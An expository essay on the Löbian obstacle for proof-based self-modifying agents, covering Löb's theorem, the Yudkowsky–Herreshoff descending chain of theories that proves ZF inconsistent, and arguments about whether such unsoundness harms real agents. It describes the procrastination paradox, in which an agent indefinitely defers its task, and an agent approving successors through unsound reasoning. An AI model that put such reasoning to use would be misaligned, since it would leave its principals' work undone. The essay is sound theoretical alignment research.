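# Does unsoundness at nonstandard depths matter for real self-modifying agents?

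## Background: trusting a successor's proofs

A self-modifying agent is a machine that can rewrite its own program or build another machine to carry on its work. Mathematical studies of such agents often start from an idealised agent that acts only after proving, in a formal system of axioms, that the action serves its goal. This agent has to rely on what later versions of itself will prove, but theorems of logic sharply limit what a formal system can prove about the reliability of another system as strong as itself. Some designs avoid this limit and let an agent approve an endless line of successors. In these designs the agent reasons in a theory that is free of contradiction but proves something false about the whole numbers.

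The falsehood never shows up at any number a computer could write down. Only a "nonstandard" number, larger than all the ordinary ones, could make the statement true. A theory is *sound* if all its theorems are true, so logicians would call this defect unsoundness at nonstandard depths. Some researchers conclude that a real agent can ignore the defect because it builds only finitely many successors. Others reply that the defect lets an agent put off its task forever, and a third group doubts that proofs are the right model for AI systems that learn their behaviour from data. Judging between these views requires a clear description of the agent and a few results from logic.

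### An agent that acts only on proofs

Fallenstein and Soares (2014) gave a compact version of the model in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Their agent makes one observation, *o*, and chooses one action, *a*. It has a definition of EU(*o*, *a*), the expected utility of taking that action after that observation. Proofs can refer to this definition, so the agent never has to calculate the value. The agent also has a default action, *d*, which might be to do nothing.

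A component called the suggester tries to improve on the default. The suggester may be very clever, and nobody has to trust it, because it must hand over a formal proof along with each action it proposes. The proof has to establish that

EU(*o*, *a*) ≥ EU(*o*, *d*)

in some fixed theory *T*. A theory here means a set of axioms and rules of inference for which a machine can check whether any given text is a valid proof. The agent runs that check. If the proof is valid it takes action *a*, and otherwise it takes the default. The design closely resembles Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement.

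The designer's argument for this architecture is that the agent always takes either the default action or one that *T* proves to be at least as good. So if the theorems of *T* are true, the agent never does worse than the default.

Nothing in the model sets self-modification apart. An action fixes both what the agent does to the outside world and what internal state it ends up in, so building a successor is one more action, and so is leaving the code as it stands. A *successor* is any agent that another agent builds, or the later version of an agent that rewrites itself. Suppose then that a parent, reasoning in *T*, considers building a successor of the same design, with its own suggester, its own default and a theory *T*′. To get that action past its own check, the parent must prove three things:

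1. The expected utility of building the successor is the average, over everything the successor might observe next, of the expected utility of what the successor then does.
2. If the successor always took its own default action, the result would be at least as good as the parent's default.
3. Whatever the successor actually does, it does at least as well as its own default.

The first two are facts about the environment, and Fallenstein and Soares simply assume that the parent can prove them. All the trouble comes from the claim that the successor never does worse than its own default. By reading the successor's source code, the parent can prove that in each situation the successor either takes its default, in which case there is nothing to show, or takes an action for which it holds a valid *T*′-proof that the action is at least as good. So the parent has established "*T*′ proves that this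 action is at least as good". It needs "this action is at least as good". To pass from one to the other, it needs a principle of the form

if *T*′ proves φ, then φ.

The *soundness schema* for *T*′ is the whole collection of these statements, one for each formula φ. The collection cannot shrink to a single sentence such as "everything *T*′ proves is true". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, a theory's language contains no formula that defines truth for that same language, which is a theorem of Alfred Tarski's, so one has to go formula by formula. (Fallenstein and Soares use a slightly stronger form, in which φ may speak of an arbitrary number *n*, because the parent has to cover every observation and every action at once, and numbers can code for both.)

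The parent cannot check the successor's proofs itself because they do not exist yet. They depend on observations that nobody has made, and they will come from a suggester that may be far better than the parent's. Fallenstein and Soares argue in *Vingean Reflection* that an agent must reason about smarter successors abstractly, since it cannot predict in detail what they will do. The mathematician Nik Weaver (2013) observes in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* that delegating to another agent means affirming in advance every judgement it might ever make, which is harder than approving one particular judgement it has already made.

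The model is an idealisation, and Fallenstein and Soares call its reliance on formal logic unrealistic. They keep it because formal logic, though a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, is a natural one for reasoning about source code, and because they expect many of the difficulties it exposes to have analogues in systems that do not use proofs.

### Löb's theorem

The usual theory for reasoning about whole numbers is Peano Arithmetic, or PA. It has a few axioms about adding one, addition and multiplication, and an axiom of induction for every formula in its language. ZFC, the standard axiom system of set theory, is far stronger and covers nearly all ordinary mathematics.

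A theory is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction. It is *sound* if every arithmetical statement it proves is true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Sound theories are consistent, because one half of any contradiction is false. But some consistent theories are unsound, and the dispute about self-modifying agents concerns these theories.

Take the soundness schema for a theory *S* and let φ be "0 = 1". The resulting instance is "if *S* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and since 0 does not equal 1, this amounts to the statement that *S* is consistent. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic proves its own consistency. No such theory, therefore, proves its whole soundness schema. Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, a set of lecture slides, gives a derivation that takes only a few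 lines:

- Gödel's technique of diagonalization yields a sentence γ for which *S* proves "γ holds exactly when *S* does not prove γ". It follows in *S* that if *S* proves γ, then γ is false.
- If *S* also proves its own soundness schema, then *S* proves that if *S* proves γ, then γ is true.
- Putting the two together, *S* proves "*S* does not prove γ". By the equivalence above, that is a proof of γ.
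- But now a proof of γ exists, and *S* can verify that it does. So *S* proves "*S* proves γ" as well, and *S* is inconsistent.

This argument used only one instance of the schema, the one for γ. It leaves open whether a theory could prove the schema for other sentences, such as those an agent cares about. Martin Löb settled this in 1955 with *Löb's theorem*, which states that a theory at least as strong as PA proves "if this theory proves φ, then φ" only when it already proves φ.

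*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates Löb's theorem with the Riemann Hypothesis, an open conjecture about the prime numbers. Most mathematicians would accept that *if* PA proves the hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true. This conditional seems safe to claim even if the hypothesis is false and nobody knows it. But by Löb's theorem, PA can prove the conditional only if it can prove the hypothesis itself. So if the hypothesis is false and PA proves the conditional, PA has a false theorem.

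The reason is Gödel's theorem again, applied to a larger theory. Suppose *S* proves "if *S* proves φ, then φ", and let *T* be *S* with "φ is false" added as an axiom. Then *T* proves that *S* does not prove φ. This is equivalent to *T* being consistent, so *T* proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, *T* is therefore inconsistent, which means *S* proves φ.

### Why a parent cannot approve a copy of itself

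A designer would naturally want the parent and successor to use the same theory, so that *T* = *T*′. An agent that mostly wants small improvements to its own code would leave its rules of proof alone. Löb's theorem blocks this in one of two ways, depending on which theory the designer picks.

The designer could define a theory *T* that includes its own soundness schema among its axioms, but *T* would be inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show how this affects the agent through the instance of the schema that the parent needs, which is the one for the formula "this action is at least as good as the successor's default". By Löb's theorem, if *T* proves that instance, *T* already proves the formula, for every observation and every action. *T* would therefore prove that no policy is worse than the default, and any proposal would pass the agent's check. The agent could also justify leaving a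 task undone at every step on the ground that a later version will do it, which is the *procrastination paradox*.

The designer might instead use an ordinary theory that is widely believed to be consistent, such as PA or ZFC. Such a theory lacks the schema, so the parent cannot infer from the successor's having a proof that what it proves is true. The parent therefore finds no proof that the successor is acceptable and falls back on its default, though it has not shown that the successor is dangerous. This happens even when the successor's code is identical to the parent's. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in 2013, and it is now called the *Löbian obstacle*.

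By Löb's theorem, a parent can vouch for a successor's proof of φ exactly when the parent can already prove φ itself, so it can delegate only the conclusions for which it needs no help. Weaver mentions one way around this, which is to forbid the successor to act. The successor then serves as a theorem-proving assistant that hands its proofs back for inspection. In the case of self-modification, this could mean that some parts of the source code cannot be rewritten. This is safe enough, but it doesn't let an agent hand over its work.

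### Adding trust from below

No theory that is consistent and contains PA proves its own soundness schema, but a stronger theory can prove the schema of a weaker one. This suggests a ladder of theories. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with the soundness schema for Tₙ as extra axioms. Since PA is sound, each added schema is true, so every theory on the ladder is sound.

An agent that reasons in T₇ can now approve a successor that reasons in T₆, because T₇ contains the schema that the parent's argument needs. That successor can approve one that reasons in T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent reasons in T₀ and cannot approve another successor this way. Fallenstein and Soares, who build the same ladder on ZFC, understandably find it unsatisfying as a solution. The agent also loses some mathematics with every rewrite. For example, T₇ proves that T₆ is consistent, but T₆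 does not. Later versions reason from fewer axioms, even if they are faster or better informed.

Starting with a stronger theory allows more rewrites, but still only finitely many. A designer could start with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, or could pool the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂, … into one theory that proves the soundness of each of them. But the pooled theory does not prove its own soundness, so the first successor has to reason in some particular Tₙ, which leaves at most *n* rewrites. Extending the hierarchy past the pooled theory with infinite ordinals (the numbers set theorists use to count beyond the finite) does not help either, because every strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

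An endless line of successors would need an infinite sequence of theories, each proving the soundness of the next. Logicians can build such *descending chains*, but the ones at issue here all contain a false theorem.

### Claims about some number and claims about every number

How a consistent theory can harbour a falsehood depends on the form of the claim. Two forms matter for agents.

A *Σ1 claim* states that some number has a property that a computation can check. "The button is pressed at some step" is a Σ1 claim if a computer can simulate the button's surroundings and check any given step. A *Π1 claim* states that every number has such a property. "The disaster does not happen at any step" is a Π1 claim. Fallenstein and Soares give the example that, for every time ℓ, an AI has not destroyed the world up to time ℓ. The negation of a Σ1 claim is a Π1 claim, and vice versa.

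The consistency of PA is also on this list. Gödel assigned a number to every possible proof, so a computation can check whether a given number codes a proof of "0 = 1" from the axioms of PA. "PA is consistent" is then the Π1 claim that no number codes such a proof, and "PA is inconsistent" is the Σ1 claim that some number does.

The two forms differ in whether a consistent theory can prove them when they are false. A false Π1 claim has a counterexample, a specific number at which the check fails, and any theory with basic arithmetic can prove that the check fails there. If such a theory also proved the claim, it would contradict itself. So a consistent theory with basic arithmetic never proves a false Π1 claim, even if the theory is unsound.

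Σ1 claims have no such protection. If "some number has the property" is false, the theory can prove separately that 0 lacks the property, that 1 lacks it, and so on. But a proof is finite, so it can use only finitely many of these facts, and no finite number of them contradicts the claim that some larger number has the property. A theory can therefore prove of each particular number that it lacks the property, and also prove that some number has it, without contradicting itself.

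### A consistent theory that proves a falsehood

The standard example takes one line to define. Start with PA and add the axiom "PA is inconsistent". Call the result *P*.

*P* is consistent. If it proved a contradiction, PA could refute the added axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out given that PA is consistent. *P* is nonetheless unsound, because its extra axiom is a false Σ1 claim. The axiom asserts that some number codes a proof of "0 = 1" from the axioms of PA, and no number does.

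Suppose a program goes through 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, checking whether each number codes a PA-proof of "0 = 1", and halts if it finds one. The program runs forever. *P* correctly proves that it has not halted after ten numbers, after a million, or after 10¹⁰⁰. But *P* also proves that it halts. Someone who tested *P* by asking about one bound after another would get only correct answers, even if they continued for as long as the universe lasted.

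Mathematicians make sense of this by asking what kind of structure could satisfy the axioms of *P*. Gödel also proved that every consistent theory has a structure that satisfies it. In any structure that satisfies *P*, some object serves as the number that codes a proof of "0 = 1". That object cannot be an ordinary number, because *P* proves of each ordinary number that it codes no such proof. So the structure contains extra objects, which come after all the ordinary numbers, and repeatedly subtracting one from an extra object never reaches an ordinary number. These extra objects are called nonstandard numbers, and a structure that satisfies the axioms of arithmetic but contains them is a *nonstandard model*. Nobody could write out the "proof" that such a number codes, since its length is itself nonstandard.

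PA is sound and has nonstandard models alongside the ordinary numbers, so having such models does not by itself mean that something is wrong with a theory. *P* has only nonstandard models, because the ordinary numbers do not satisfy its extra axiom.

If a button is pressed when the search program halts, an agent that reasons in *P* can prove that the button is pressed at some step, even though it never is. But if the agent proves that a particular disaster happens at no step, the disaster never happens, because *P* is consistent and the claim is Π1.

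## The false theorem in the descending chain

The ladder of theories starts from PA, so agents stepping down it reach the bottom after finitely many rewrites. In their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff remove the bottom by defining an endless sequence of theories T–0, T–1, T–2 and so on, in which every theory takes its extra axioms from the one after it. (The dash is part of the name and distinguishes these theories from the rungs T₀, T₁, T₂ of the ladder.) An agent that reasons in T–0 can approve a successor that reasons in T–1, that successor can approve one that reasons in T–2, and so on without end.

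### The chain without a guard

The obvious way to build such a sequence is to let each T–n be PA together with the soundness schema for T–(n+1).

The definition is circular, since nobody can write down T–0 before T–1, or T–1 before T–2. Definitions of this kind still pick out exactly one sequence of theories, so the circularity is not the problem. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents the proof, which is by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein. The note comes from a December 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked. A solution exists because Gödel's diagonalization, the technique behind the sentence γ above, can produce all the theories at once.

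The proof that the solution is unique uses Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves that two solutions agree, meaning that they have the same theorems. Every theory in either solution contains PA, so it proves this too and can convert one solution's extra axioms into the other's. The two solutions therefore agree. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if PA proves that the solutions agree, then they agree". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that they agree.

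This uniqueness makes every theory in the simple chain inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every φ, so its soundness schema implies every φ, including "0 = 1". A sequence of inconsistent theories therefore satisfies the definition, and because the definition has only one solution, the chain is that sequence. Stiennon also gives a more direct argument. Diagonalization yields a theory *U* that consists of PA and its own soundness schema. The sequence in which every entry is *U* fits the definition, so by uniqueness it is the chain, and Gödel's theorem shows that *U* is inconsistent.

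### How the guard works

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff keep the circular definition but put a condition, ψ(*n*), in front of each axiom. Their T–n is PA together with, for every formula φ,

if ψ(*n*), then: if T–(n+1) proves φ, then φ.

Here ψ(*n*) is the claim that the number *n* does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF (ZFC set theory without the axiom of choice).

A computer can check any one of these claims by decoding the number and testing whether the result is a valid ZF proof that ends in a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the test always fails, and PA can prove that it fails for each number. An agent that reasons in T–0 therefore verifies that 0 codes no such proof, drops the guard, and has the full soundness schema for T–1, which it needs to approve a successor that reasons in T–1. The successor does the same with the number 1, and the agent at generation one million does the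 same with 1,000,000. Each generation only has to check one number and never has to settle whether ZF is consistent.

The guard blocks the collapse because PA cannot prove that every *n* satisfies ψ, which is the statement that ZF is consistent. If PA proved it, the stronger theory ZF would prove it too, and ZF would then be inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The sequence of inconsistent theories shows the effect of the new definition. If T–(n+1) is inconsistent, the guarded axioms of T–n reduce to the single claim that ψ(*n*) is false. For each particular *n*, PA refutes that claim by computation, so T–n is inconsistent too. But Stiennon's uniqueness theorem applies only if PA proves that the sequence fits the definition for all *n* together. If some *n* did fail ψ, the theory with that index would just be PA, and the guarded axioms would add no contradiction. PA cannot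 rule this out, so the theorem does not apply and the collapse does not follow.

The chain resembles a sequence that Albert Visser constructed in 1988, in which every theory proves the soundness schema of the next. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) describe Visser's sequence in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*. In their version, the guard holds at *n* if no number up to and including *n* codes a contradiction in ZF. They remark that descending sequences generally depend on self-reference or other ad hoc tricks, and that it may not be possible to build one from natural theories alone.

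### Why the guarded chain is consistent

The chain is consistent provided that ZF is. The shortest proof asks what ZF can establish about the chain on the supposition that ZF itself is inconsistent. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, uses an argument of this type for a related chain, in which each theory proves only the consistency of the next, and describes it as a variation on the proof for Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's. Łełyk and Walsh give nearly the same argument for Visser's sequence. Applied to T–0, it goes like this:

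1. Work inside ZF and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest number *n* that codes a contradiction in ZF, so ψ(*n*) is false.
2. PA can check that ψ(*n*) is false, so the guarded axioms of T–n have no force, and T–n proves just what PA proves.
3. T–(n−1) is then PA plus the soundness schema for PA, which is the first rung above PA on the ladder. T–(n−2) is the second rung, and T–0 is the *n*th.
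4. ZF proves that every rung of the ladder is sound. Hence T–0 is consistent.

So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T–0 is consistent", and hence the contrapositive, "if T–0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". If T–0 were in fact inconsistent, ZF could verify a proof of the contradiction. ZF would then prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent. Given that ZF is consistent, T–0 is consistent too.

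The consistency of each later theory follows from that of the one before. If T–1 were inconsistent, T–0 could prove it. But T–0 also proves that T–1 is consistent, so T–0 would be inconsistent too. The same argument applies to T–1 and T–2, and so on down the chain.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's own proof that T–0 is consistent traces a supposed contradiction through the chain. They work in a theory slightly stronger than PA that can express which arithmetical statements are true. If T–0 proves "0 = 1", that proof has a first false line. The line cannot be an axiom of PA or follow by logic from true lines, so it must be one of the guarded axioms. That axiom is false only if ψ(0) is true and T–1 proves some false φ. The proof of φ in T–1 must also have a first false line, which is again a guarded axiom, so ψ(1) is true and T–2 proves something false. The same reasoning applies to every theory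 in the chain, so ψ holds at every number, which means that ZF is consistent. The theory they work in is too weak to prove that ZF is consistent, so T–0 cannot contain a contradiction.

The tracing argument also shows where the design allows error. On the ladder, the same search would end at PA and find no false theorem, because PA is sound. In the chain, the search never ends. T–0 can have a false theorem because T–1 has one, and T–1 because T–2 has one, with no theory in which the error began. Consistency proofs of this sort rule out contradictions, but they don't establish soundness, and T–0 is unsound.

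### What T–0 proves

The false theorem is "some *n* fails ψ". In plain terms, T–0 proves that ZF is inconsistent.

One quick argument for this starts by assuming, in T–0, that every *n* satisfies ψ. All the guards can then be dropped, and it seems that adding one to every index would turn any proof in T–0 into a proof in T–1. Since T–0 proves the soundness of T–1, it would in effect prove its own soundness, and by Löb's theorem the assumption would lead to a contradiction. The weak step is adding one to every index, because a theory's index is an ordinary number and a proof may use facts about that number. For example, a proof that relies on 1 being odd fails when 1 is replaced by 2.

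The conclusion is still correct, and another derivation reaches it without shifting any proofs. This derivation is a reconstruction, not taken from a published proof, but it uses only standard results. Let Uₙ be T–n plus the axiom "every *n* satisfies ψ". The aim is to show that U₀ is inconsistent.

1. *Each Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent.* Reason in Uₙ, and suppose Uₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. Then T–(n+1) proves that some number fails ψ, since the added axiom is the only difference between the two. Because of its own added axiom, Uₙ has ψ(*n*), and with it the soundness schema for T–(n+1). So some number does fail ψ, which contradicts the added axiom. The argument is the same for every *n*, and PA can confirm this for all *n* at once.
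2. *Each Uₘ proves C*, where C is the claim that from some point on every Uₙ is consistent. By the previous step, Uₘ proves that Uₘ₊₁ is consistent. It also proves that Uₘ₊₁ proves the consistency of Uₘ₊₂. That is a Π1 claim, and a consistent theory with basic arithmetic proves no false Π1 claims, so Uₘ₊₂ is consistent as well. By induction, so are all the later ones. Again PA can confirm the argument for every *m*.
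3. *PA plus C proves its own consistency.* According to C, some Uₘ is consistent. This Uₘ contains PA and proves C, so it proves everything that PA plus C proves. If it contains no contradiction, neither does PA plus C.
4. *U₀ is inconsistent.* By Gödel's second theorem, PA plus C is inconsistent. U₀ contains PA and proves C, and it is therefore inconsistent too.

U₀ is T–0 plus "every *n* satisfies ψ", and it is inconsistent, so T–0 proves that some *n* fails ψ. The same argument works for every T–n, so every theory in the chain proves this false statement.

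Two published results give the same answer. One is a theorem of Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay, recorded by Łełyk and Walsh. It implies that no program can list a sequence of consistent theories extending PA if PA proves, as one general statement, that each theory proves the consistency of the next. Step 1 shows that PA does prove this of the Uₙ, so at least one of them is inconsistent. The theory before it then proves both that the inconsistent theory is consistent and that it is not, so that theory is inconsistent too, and the same argument applies to each earlier theory back to U₀. T–0, T–1 and the rest can be consistent because PA cannot prove the general statement about them, even though each does prove the consistency of the next.

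Stiennon's uniqueness theorem also implies that every Uₙ is inconsistent. Because Uₙ has every guard available, it amounts to PA, the axiom "every *n* satisfies ψ", and the soundness schema for Uₙ₊₁, which is the simple chain with one more axiom. A sequence of inconsistent theories satisfies this definition, and by the theorem no other sequence does.

Łełyk and Walsh state that the theories in Visser's sequence are not 1-consistent. A theory is 1-consistent if it is compatible with every true Π1 claim, or equivalently if it proves no false Σ1 claim. Visser's theories therefore prove a false Σ1 claim, and "some *n* fails ψ" is also a Σ1 claim.

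### Would a different guard help?

None of the four steps depends on what ψ(*n*) claims about *n*. For any condition that a designer puts in place of ψ, T–0 proves that the condition fails somewhere. This lets a designer test other guards quickly.

If the guard is "*n* equals *n*", which can never fail, then T–0 proves that some number is not equal to itself, so it is inconsistent. A guard that PA proves to hold everywhere has no effect, so this case is the same as the simple chain.

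Another possible guard holds at *n* if *n* does not code a proof of a contradiction in PA. This guard holds at every number, but PA cannot prove that it does. T–0 proves that T–1 is sound, and T–1 contains PA, so T–0 proves that PA is consistent. But T–0 also proves that the guard fails somewhere, and therefore that PA is inconsistent, so T–0 is again inconsistent. The guard has to refer to a theory whose consistency T–0 cannot prove, and ZF is strong enough.

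If a designer picks another suitable guard to keep the agent from proving ZF inconsistent, the agent will prove some other false statement instead. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a more general theorem, due to Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, that no change to the axioms can avoid this problem in a chain of theories that extend PA and each prove the soundness of the next.

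The ZF guard in particular is awkward because the agent rejects an assumption its designers rely on to trust it. They believe T–0 is consistent because ZF is consistent, but the agent can prove that ZF is inconsistent.

### How deep the failure lies

If ZF is consistent, every ordinary number satisfies ψ, and T–0 proves this of each one separately. Like the theory *P* from earlier, T–0 therefore has only nonstandard models, and in each model the number that fails ψ is nonstandard.

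A theory can have only nonstandard models without proving anything false in the language of arithmetic. Diagonal Argument's *Nonstandard Arithmetic* (2020), a discussion thread on a mathematics blog, mentions two ways to extend PA so that only nonstandard models remain. One is to add the axiom "PA is inconsistent", which gives *P*. The other is to add a new symbol *c* and the axioms "*c* is greater than 0", "*c* is greater than 1", and so on without end. Any proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, and some ordinary number is large enough to satisfy those few. The second extension therefore proves nothing in the language of arithmetic that PA doesn't already prove, so it has no false theorem there. T–0 is like *P* because its false theorem is a plain statement about whole numbers, which the agent can use as a premise in any argument.

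All this assumes that ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe. If ZF were inconsistent, some ordinary number would code a contradiction, and "some *n* fails ψ" would be true. The chain would then be sound up to that number but would no longer support an endless line of successors.

### The agent's mistake about its successors

The theorem about ZF also affects what the agent can prove about its own future. This is easiest to follow with a guard that really does run out, so suppose the designer replaces ψ(*n*) with "*n* is less than 1,000,000". From T–1,000,000 onwards the guarded axioms have no force, and the theories prove only what PA proves. T–0 is then the millionth rung of the ladder, and every theory in the sequence is sound. The agent in T–0 can prove that its line of successors will end, and the line does stop after a million rewrites.

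With the ZF guard, the agent in T–0 reaches the same conclusion by the same reasoning. It proves that some number fails ψ, so there is a smallest such number, *m*. It then proves that T–m has the same theorems as PA, so an agent reasoning in T–m lacks the soundness schema for the next theory and cannot approve a successor that uses that theory. It concludes that the line of approved successors stops after *m* rewrites. In fact the line never stops, because the guard holds at every ordinary number.

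The agent proves that some generation will have no successor, which is false, but it cannot say which generation that will be. For any particular generation, such as 1,000 or 10¹⁰⁰, it correctly proves that the agent at that generation will be able to approve a successor.

The two versions of the guard differ in what happens after *m*. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's ψ(*n*) tests a single number, so it could fail at *m* and hold again at *m* + 1, and the theories after the break might have some force again. With the guard that Łełyk and Walsh use for Visser's sequence, one failure switches off the extra axioms permanently. An agent in either chain proves that its line will break, but the break never happens, so the difference between the guards affects only the generations that would come after it.

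## The case that the defect is harmless

An agent that reasons in T–0 proves that ZF is inconsistent and that its own line of successors will end. Both statements are false, but they matter only if they change what the agent does. There are three arguments that they don't change its behavior, or that they change it only for certain goals. The arguments rely on the size of the universe, what an agent can observe, and a theorem about consistent theories.

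### A finite universe

A physical agent builds finitely many successors and runs for finitely many steps. The agent at generation *n* needs the guard to hold at the number *n*, and the guard holds at every ordinary number. So no agent that anyone builds will reach the break in the chain that T–0 proves to exist.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, goes further and argues that such an agent doesn't need a theory of infinitely many numbers. He starts from the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe can hold no more than 10¹²⁰ bits of information. Such a universe has finitely many possible states, so if an agent's memory cannot outgrow the universe, there are only finitely many possible environments, histories of interaction, utility functions and agent programs. Hibbard claims that for any fixed limit on the size of the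 environment, the theory of these objects is consistent, complete (it proves or disproves every statement in its language) and decidable (a program can work out which).

The claim rests on a procedure that Hibbard (2015) describes in more detail in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose the only objects are 0, 1 and 2. Then "some object has the property" means "0 has it, or 1 has it, or 2 has it", and "every object has the property" means "0 has it, and 1 has it, and 2 has it". Replacing every "some" and "every" in this way leaves a finite number of statements about particular objects, joined by "and", "or" and "not". A program can look up whether each statement is true and combine the results. This works for any finite number of objects.

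A fixed limit on the number of steps removes the defect completely. In a world that lasts a million steps, "the button is pressed at some step" is a million claims joined by "or", so a theory that refutes each of them refutes the whole. *P* and T–0 can refute each case and still prove that there is a case somewhere, because their list of cases has no end.

Hibbard's logic has substantial drawbacks, most of which he acknowledges. One is that its decision procedure may require too much computation. His book allows for 10¹²⁴ bits over the next trillion years, which gives up to 2 to the power 10¹²⁴ states. A statement about all of them would expand into more clauses than the universe could store. Hibbard hopes that equations and procedures can replace some of these lists of clauses. But he accepts that an agent with limited memory may have no usable decision procedure and may have to search for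 ordinary proofs, some of which it will miss even though the theory is complete.

The logic also cannot express its own consistency, because that statement is about the codes of all possible proofs and a finite domain has room for only finitely many. Hibbard counts this as an advantage, since Gödel's second theorem then does not apply. But to approve a successor, a parent needs the principle "if *T*′ proves φ, then φ", which also covers every proof the successor might find. The parent could restrict the principle to proofs that have a code in the domain. Hibbard points out that this is not enough, because an agent can work through a proof without holding all of it in memory at once, and so can prove statements whose proofs are too long to have a code.

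His reply to the Löbian obstacle is that any statement about a successor and its environment belongs to a theory with a finite domain, so it cannot lead to a contradiction. This gives a human designer, who looks at the theory from outside, good reason to trust the whole line of agents. It helps the parent less, because the parent has to derive the successor's reliability inside a proof.

A finite universe does not by itself protect an agent that keeps using T–0. When the agent proves that something happens "at some step", "some" still ranges over all numbers, however few steps the universe has left. A time limit affects the agent's proofs only if the agent's axioms include it. A later section covers both known and unknown deadlines.

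Defending T–0 on these grounds also has the awkward consequence that, if the line of successors is finite and the designer can put a bound on it, the designer doesn't need an unsound theory. Hibbard takes the Planck time, about 10⁻⁴³ seconds, as the shortest possible time step, and a trillion years contains fewer than 10⁶³ of these. A designer could therefore start an agent at rung 10⁶³ of the ladder of sound theories, and it would not reach the bottom in a trillion years even if it rewrote itself at every Planck time.

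Hibbard does not defend T–0. He thinks that agents in our universe will have more trouble with inaccurate models of their environment and with limits on memory and speed than with the logic. His agents can still search for proofs in PA if asked, as human mathematicians do, but they don't need PA to decide what to do.

### No observation exposes the error

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who built the chain, concede that any physical situation in which the false belief hurts the agent should also show that ZF is consistent. This gives some support to the view that the defect is harmless.

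For example, suppose a machine runs the endless search from the background section, but looks for a contradiction in ZF and rings a bell if it finds one. T–0 proves that the bell will ring, but, like *P*, it makes only correct predictions about any particular time. The agent is wrong only about the whole endless run, which nobody can ever observe.

To show at a definite moment that the agent is wrong, someone would need a device that completes the infinite search for a contradiction in ZF and reports finding none, which would demonstrate that ZF is consistent. A machine that ran each step twice as fast as the one before could do this, because it would finish infinitely many steps in a finite time. No known physics allows such a machine, and it is impossible in Hibbard's universe.

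If the report did arrive and the evidence was good, a sensible agent would add "no number codes a contradiction in ZF" to its axioms. The previous section showed that T–0 with this addition is inconsistent, so every proposal would pass the agent's check. The defence therefore depends on such evidence never turning up, or on the agent being able to give up its axioms when it does.

The concession also misses a more ordinary case, in which an agent pays now for something it expects at no particular time. Suppose somebody offers the agent a ticket that pays a million dollars when the bell rings. The agent proves that the ticket will pay out one day, and if it doesn't mind waiting, it buys the ticket for almost any price below a million. It has lost its money, but nothing ever happens that contradicts its expectations, because it didn't expect the bell to ring by any particular time. The situation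 still "shows" ZF to be consistent, in the sense that the ticket stays worthless only because ZF has no contradiction, but no one in the situation could learn that by observation.

Despite their concession, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not recommend T–0 for a real agent. They offer the chain as a technical demonstration that agents can get past the Löbian obstacle, and they do not want to build a reasoner that believes ZF is inconsistent. The same paper then gives a second construction whose axioms are true of the ordinary numbers. Their concession concerns only whether experience could ever refute the agent, and they also object that the agent's mathematics is wrong.

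### What consistency guarantees

The strongest argument is a theorem, so it doesn't depend on physics or on what anyone can observe. A consistent theory that contains PA proves no false Π1 claim and no false *bounded claim*, which is a claim in which every "some" and "every" has an explicit limit, such as "up to 1,000".

The background section sketched the proof for Π1 claims. The full proof has three steps. Let *T* be any consistent theory that contains PA.

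1. *PA settles every bounded claim correctly.* A bounded claim about particular numbers comes down to a finite calculation. PA can reproduce the calculation line by line, so it proves the claim if it is true and refutes it if it is false.
2. *T proves no false bounded claim.* If it did, it would also contain PA's refutation of the claim, and it would be inconsistent.
3. *T proves no false Π1 claim.* If the claim fails at some ordinary number *k*, then *T* also proves the false bounded claim that *k* has the property, which step 2 rules out.

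The argument needs very little arithmetic. Open Logic Project's *Σ1 completeness* shows that Q, which is roughly PA without induction, proves every true Σ1 claim. The key step is a special case, because "some number lacks the property" is a Σ1 claim, so Q proves it if it is true.

The proof doesn't require the other theorems of *T* to be true. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is a Π1 claim because a computer can check any given even number. If someone proved it in T–0, it would be true, even if the first line of the proof was "ZF is inconsistent". A false premise can lead T–0 to false conclusions, but never to a false Π1 claim.

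Suppose an agent that reasons in T–0 wants the world never to be destroyed, and it proves that if it builds a certain successor, then for every time *t* the world is not destroyed before *t*. Fallenstein discusses this goal and explains that it is a Π1 claim if "the world is not destroyed before time *t*" is a bounded claim. That condition holds if the world runs like a computer program and only a limited amount of computation can happen before time *t*. The whole if-then statement is then also Π1, as long as a bounded claim can describe the agent's action.

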